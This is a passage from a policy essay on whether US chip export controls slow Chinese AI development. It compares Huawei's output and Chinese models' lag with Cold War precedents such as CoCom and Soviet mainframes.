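Huawei is also working on memory, and its researchers are due to present a conference paper in February 2027 on a form of HBM with 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4, the current international standard. With more connections, each one can run more slowly while the memory moves the same amount of data, which suits China because its memory chips are slower. But the paper describes a design, and Huawei's problem is producing enough chips. Even on very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output in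 2030 would be 12 to 18 per cent of the output Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028.

### Models trained on Chinese chips

Running a finished model is easier than training one. Training on thousands of chips can take months, and a fault in one chip can interrupt the rest. In 2025 DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, it could not complete a training run, and it went back to Nvidia. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) found that in June 2026 Chinese chips were doing well at running models but still struggling with training.

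According to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026), a team led by Huawei used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to refine the behaviour of DeepSeek's V4 Pro in the later stage of its training. This stage needs much less computing power than the first, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text.

Other companies have done the first stage on Chinese chips as well:

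- The delivery company Meituan built LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), without any Nvidia hardware. Udinmwen (2026), in *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks*, reports that it beat a Google model that was a few months old.
- China Telecom trained Xing4.1-Preview, with 285 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, as Faisal (2026), in *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*, describes. On paper these equal about 6,500 H100s.

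Faisal calls Xing4.1 the largest open model trained entirely on Chinese technology, which is hard to reconcile with LongCat-2.0. Either way, Chinese chips can now train large models from start to finish. DeepSeek plans to try again with Ascend chips, this time to train its V5 model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

Developers say their main problem is a shortage of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and the ban on advanced chips was. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Yan Junjie, founder of the AI company MiniMax, gave its new M4 model only 50 points out of 100 and blamed limited computing power. Yan had an obvious reason to blame the chips for a disappointing model, but MiniMax had also redesigned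 the model so that only about 0.2 per cent of the data enters each calculation, and he said its overall efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months. A company with plenty of chips would have had less reason to economise on computing power in this way.

### How many months behind?

China is much closer to the United States in AI models than in chips. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026.

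In a separate comparison, Epoch AI (2026) found a shorter lag. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and most of which are Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026. The average difference in score was eight points. But Epoch AI also reports that the best score has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate an eight-point gap equals about seven months of progress.

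The two answers differ because companies release new models at irregular intervals. The first method counts the months since an American model first reached the Chinese score, so the result can jump by months when a single model comes out. The second divides the difference in points by the average rate of progress. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit smooth lines to both countries' results and measure the distance between them. That is probably the best way to compare countries, although it reacts slowly when one suddenly speeds up.

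Chinese and business media often give the difference as a percentage instead. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent. Even when accurate, these figures are of little use for measuring the gap in time, because when the best models get nearly every question right, a weaker one can score within a few per cent of them and still be many months behind on harder work.

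Average scores can also hide weaknesses in particular areas. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released that July, was significantly worse at hacking tasks than the best recent models. All these comparisons use released models, so they exclude any that laboratories have kept private.

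A seven-month lag in models doesn't mean that Huawei's chips are nearly as good as Nvidia's, because Chinese companies trained many of their models on American chips that they had bought, stockpiled or rented. They also train models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation. A US official told Reuters in November 2026 that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, and two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

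The lag may now be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as export controls tighten and American companies crack down on distillation. It would be hard to tell how much of that lag the chip controls caused. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the first controls took effect, so it can't show how far behind Chinese models would have been without them.

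## Which precedents fit AI development under sanctions

The best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by about seven months. Soviet computers lagged further behind, but AI improves much faster than mainframes did, so each month of lag matters more.

### What a year's lag is worth

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has been falling about 13-fold a year, halving roughly every three months. At that rate, the gap formula gives a 13-fold gap for a one-year lag, slightly more than the 11-fold gap calculated for a mainframe seven years late, assuming that performance for the money doubled every two years.

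The 13-fold figure is an average. The cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge extra for a new capability until competitors appear. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year.

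| Lag | Gap if cost falls 4.7-fold a year | 13-fold a year | 75-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 4.2 times |
| 7 months | 2.5 times | 4.5 times | 12 times |
| 1 year | 4.7 times | 13 times | 75 times |

A seven-month lag in the newest capabilities could be as large a gap as a seven-year lag was in mainframes. The last column overstates the longer lags, though, because the cost doesn't keep falling that fast.

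A more serious objection to the whole table is that its formula assumes the follower pays what the leader paid at the time, as if the follower were cut off from all later progress. China is not cut off. A Chinese company that matches a year-old American model can use algorithms that nobody had a year ago, so its costs have fallen too. The seven-month lag measures when each country first reached a score, and it is weak evidence of what each now pays to reach it.

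### When the goal stays fixed

Governments may worry more about one dangerous capability, such as expert help with making a biological weapon, than about who has the best model. The biology gets no harder as AI improves, so the capability needed stays fixed, like a bomb-maker's need for enriched uranium.

Suppose the first model with that capability took G times as much computing power to train as the embargoed country has. If better algorithms divide the requirement by a each year, the country gets there after

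t = ln G / ln a

years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put a at about six, but their range runs from one, which means no improvement at all, to 50.

| Shortage of computing power (G) | Delay if a = 2 | a = 6 | a = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.6 years | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |
| 14 times | 3.8 years | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 100 times | 6.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |

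The middle row roughly matches the difference between the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, and Huawei's centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The table overstates the embargo's effect by assuming that the country gets no more chips, and understates it by assuming that the country learns of better algorithms immediately.

Even a hundredfold shortage delays a fixed goal by less than three years at the central estimate. The delay may be shorter still for someone who only wants to run a model. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Chip controls can hardly keep a capability from anyone once it runs on such a card.

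Critics of the controls can cite Kemp's account of centrifuges, in which the technical barrier disappeared while governments were still relying on it. Supporters can reply that Iran's delays were valuable because they gave other governments time to act. Delaying AI would be valuable too if governments used the time to prepare vaccines or repair software. Delay can also matter when defenders keep improving, because a hacker using year-old AI may face defenders using current AI.

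### Which uses need chips in bulk

A single smuggled computer could serve a Soviet design office for years, and some military uses of AI need little more hardware than that. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which works on nuclear weapons, obtained advanced Intel and Nvidia chips despite being on the American blacklist. Versions of these chips were for sale on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. An embargo is unlikely to stop such small purchases.

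Training a large model takes far more chips, but perhaps no more than China can make. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American company Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Some of these models were among the best in the world. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, so 40,000 of them running at 40 per cent of that speed would finish 10^26 operations in about ten weeks. Huawei is expected to make the equivalent of some 880,000 H100s in 2026, and one such run would occupy about a twentieth of them.

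This calculation overstates China's capacity, because Huawei's chips have had trouble with long training runs and a developer also needs computing power for the experiments that come before the final run. Still, it suggests that the chip shortage alone won't keep China from training a model of that size.

Serving a model to the public requires computing on a large scale. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Huawei expects to earn about $12 billion from AI chips in all of 2026. The figures aren't directly comparable because Anthropic's spending also covers infrastructure, but the gap is still large.

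| Use of AI | Chips needed | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| One weapons or intelligence project | A few to a few thousand | Milling machines for the Leningrad shipyard |
| Training one large model | Tens of thousands for some weeks or months | The enrichment plant at Natanz, where many weak machines did the work of fewer good ones |
| Serving AI to a whole economy | Millions, with regular replacements | The ES mainframes, which worked but were always scarce |
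| Staying at the frontier | A supply that grows every year | The Elbrus and its late chips |

The controls are therefore weakest against the small, secret military projects that American officials mention most often, and strongest against ordinary commercial use. The CIA saw a similar pattern in the Soviet Union, where it thought high-priority projects had enough computers while civilian industry went short. A supporter of the controls could answer that armies will also want AI in bulk, with agents running around the clock in every headquarters. If so, military use will resemble the mainframe case.

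### Better algorithms in place of chips

Ho and colleagues also estimated how fast leading models would improve without more computing power. They first measured the effect of computing power alone in three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because Meta had trained the different sizes within each family by the same method. They attributed the rest of the progress among leading models to better methods and data. On their scale, leading models improve by about 0.55 points a year, and would still improve by about 0.3 if computing power stayed constant.

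A country with a frozen supply of chips could thus keep up slightly more than half the pace, provided it learned the same methods. This estimate is very uncertain. The second figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, which would put the share of the pace it could keep up between a fifth and nine-tenths.

Kaplan writes that algorithms have contributed more than computing power to recent gains. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) takes an example from his figures. Three successive Claude models were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on a general index. Kaplan credits such gains to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. That stage also needs chips, so the example doesn't show that models can improve without them.

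Better data can also replace some computing power. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12, while better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. This should help developers who are behind, because anyone can download public text collections, though leading companies keep their best data private.

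Many algorithms work best for developers who already have plenty of chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with its predecessor, the LSTM. In their small experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach a modest standard, and one twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. They extrapolate that two changes whose benefits grow with computing power account for most of the algorithmic progress they could trace up to 2023, and conclude that large developers gained much more than small ones.

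Their figures also suggest that this handicap is modest for a country as large as China. The transformer's advantage grows by about 63 per cent for each fourfold increase in computing power, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would get a little under half of the leader's gain from that change. The tenfold shortage itself would hurt the developer much more. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, makes a compatible argument about AI companies' estimates of their progress. He guesses that they compare algorithms only months apart, so growth in computing power has little time to inflate the result. His numbers are invented for illustration, and he wants the companies to publish real ones.

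Without chips, finding new algorithms may be harder than using existing ones. Gundlach and colleagues note that a method which helps mainly at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test, so a developer who can run only small tests might discard it. Kaplan considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A follower can avoid some of this computing by waiting for the leader to discover the method, but only if the discovery leaks.

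Critics of controls have a good precedent in IBM's manuals and programs, which the West could not keep from the Soviet bloc. Algorithms are even easier to pass on, since an engineer can explain many of them in a conversation. Supporters can point to the Elbrus, a Soviet computer whose designers had good ideas but spent years waiting for parts. On present evidence, the IBM precedent seems to fit training a model better, while the Elbrus seems to fit running one widely.

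### Can China use what it gets?

The Soviet analogy is weakest on absorption. Galeev and Sastry note that Soviet-made computers were rarely exported, even within the Eastern bloc. Chinese technology companies sell worldwide and lose customers if their products are poor. Soviet managers, who had production quotas to meet, seldom faced that pressure.

China also has better access to foreign engineers than the Soviet Union had. Huawei has hired many former employees of ASML, Applied Materials and other equipment makers for a research centre with a staff of 30,000. The Soviet computer industry got two talented Americans, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, but Galeev and Sastry treat them as rare exceptions.

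Levin and colleagues agree that Chinese firms use American technology better than Soviet ones did, but in 2023 they doubted that it spreads widely through the economy. Chinese AI developers have since done well enough to weaken that doubt, at least for software. The case is harder to make for chip factories, and there is some waste similar to that seen under Soviet planning. Galeev and Sastry mention inefficient stockpiling of AI chips by Chinese companies and local governments, and a policy debate in Beijing about coordinating them better.

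Controls can still be useful against a country that absorbs technology well. A company like DeepSeek would use every chip it could get, so a capable country loses more from each chip it is denied, but it also has a better chance of making its own chips.

Levin and colleagues cite a 1966 speech about "technological fallout", the skills that spread from one industry to others when a country makes a product itself. A country that imports only finished goods doesn't gain these skills. Opponents of controls can therefore argue that Washington is giving Huawei customers and experience that Nvidia would otherwise have had. The best response is to point to East Germany, which had to subsidise its chips heavily. China's economy is vastly larger and its firms can export, so the cost is unlikely to be ruinous, but China will still have to pay for the experience.

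### The suppliers then and now

| | CoCom | Controls on China since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared threat | Most members belonged to alliances formed against the Soviet Union | The United States and Japan are more worried than the Netherlands or Germany |
| Trade with the target | At most a tenth of members' trade | China is the top trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| How members decide | Together, with each decision applying to all at once | Washington negotiates with one government at a time |
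| Who makes the key goods | Firms in several countries | Often one or a few firms, such as ASML |

CoCom had the advantage on the first three points. Negotiating separately has already weakened the current controls. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes how Washington announced controls before its partners did, and Chinese firms used the interval to stockpile chips, chemicals and lithography machines. As of 2025, South Korea had no such controls in its own law, and Japan resisted extending them to its chemical exports. Washington also gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC waivers for their factories in China. The chairman of SK Hynix's parent group said of losing the Chinese market, "We won't be able to recover."

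The last row supports the present controls. Toshiba broke CoCom's rules partly because French firms were already selling similar machines. ASML has no such rival in the most advanced lithography, so one government can block those sales by itself. Supporters of the controls can fairly claim that no CoCom member ever held so strong a position. That advantage does not extend to finished AI chips, which are small, valuable and easy to resell. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

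Neutral countries were a problem for CoCom too. The Pentagon once argued that the United States should release to them only technology it would sell directly to communist states. Levin and colleagues observe that this would have put every country outside CoCom under almost the same controls as the Soviet Union. Washington's current licence requirements for Malaysia and four other countries are a milder version of that proposal, and they risk annoying governments whose help the United States needs.

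American policy itself causes disunity among allies. In the 1970s the United States requested about half of CoCom's exceptions while pressing other members to be strict. In 2025 it opened chip controls to negotiation in trade talks with Beijing, then let Nvidia resume sales of the H20. Allies that give up sales for security have reason to object when Washington trades the same controls for minerals.

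### What no precedent covers

A finished AI model is a file, so it can be copied far more easily than a mainframe or a hall of centrifuges. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a thief could copy a secret one without taking any hardware. Developers can also learn from a model they can't download through distillation, which means training a new model on the existing one's outputs. CoCom's history offers few lessons about controlling a product whose ordinary use helps a competitor build the next version.

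AI may also speed up AI research. If so, a country with more chips could use more AI systems as researchers, and its lead might grow without any new export control. The nearest precedent is computer-aided design. A lack of good computers made it harder for Soviet engineers to design better ones, but the engineers still did most of the thinking themselves. The history of embargoes is no guide to whether AI-driven progress would accelerate or fizzle out, because that depends, as Davidson explains, on how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

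Finally, IBM never considered slowing down for the world's safety. According to Faisal, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks in November 2026 because it was concerned about AI improving itself. That is about a fifth of China's seven-month lag. Supporters of chip controls can say that a longer lead would make it easier to delay and still stay ahead. This may be their best argument, but no Cold War case tests it.

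### Measurements that would help

The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad offers a test of whether denial slows Chinese AI development. If it does, Chinese developers that depended on rented chips should fall behind those that did not, especially on work that needs a lot of computing power. If Epoch AI's index showed China's lag behind the United States growing from seven months to a year or more by 2028, that would support the case for controls. The evidence would be weaker if American developers had also sped up for unrelated reasons.

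Comparing Chinese and American companies that have similar chips would test whether Chinese institutions matter more than access to chips. If the Chinese companies still trail by as much, the chips were not the main cause. The number of hours data centres run each day would also be useful evidence, as operating hours were for Soviet computers, because importing more chips won't fix whatever leaves a data centre idle for half the day. In manufacturing, the best comparison would be between SMIC's and TSMC's yields after the same number of years with the same equipment, but neither company has published those figures.

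On the third view, Chinese substitutes will improve until the controls stop mattering. The obvious measure is Huawei's output of computing power relative to Nvidia's, starting from about 4 per cent in 2026. This should exclude chips made with stockpiled or smuggled memory, because those supplies may not last. Sales abroad would be better evidence than sales at home, where the government discourages companies from buying Nvidia's chips. If customers in countries free to buy either start choosing Huawei for its price or performance, its chips will have become good enough substitutes for them.

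None of this would show that the controls made China advance faster than it otherwise would have, which is the critics' boldest claim. To test that, researchers would need to compare controlled products with similar ones that China could still import. If Chinese makers of the controlled products gained ground faster from the same starting point, the claim would have some direct support for the first time.
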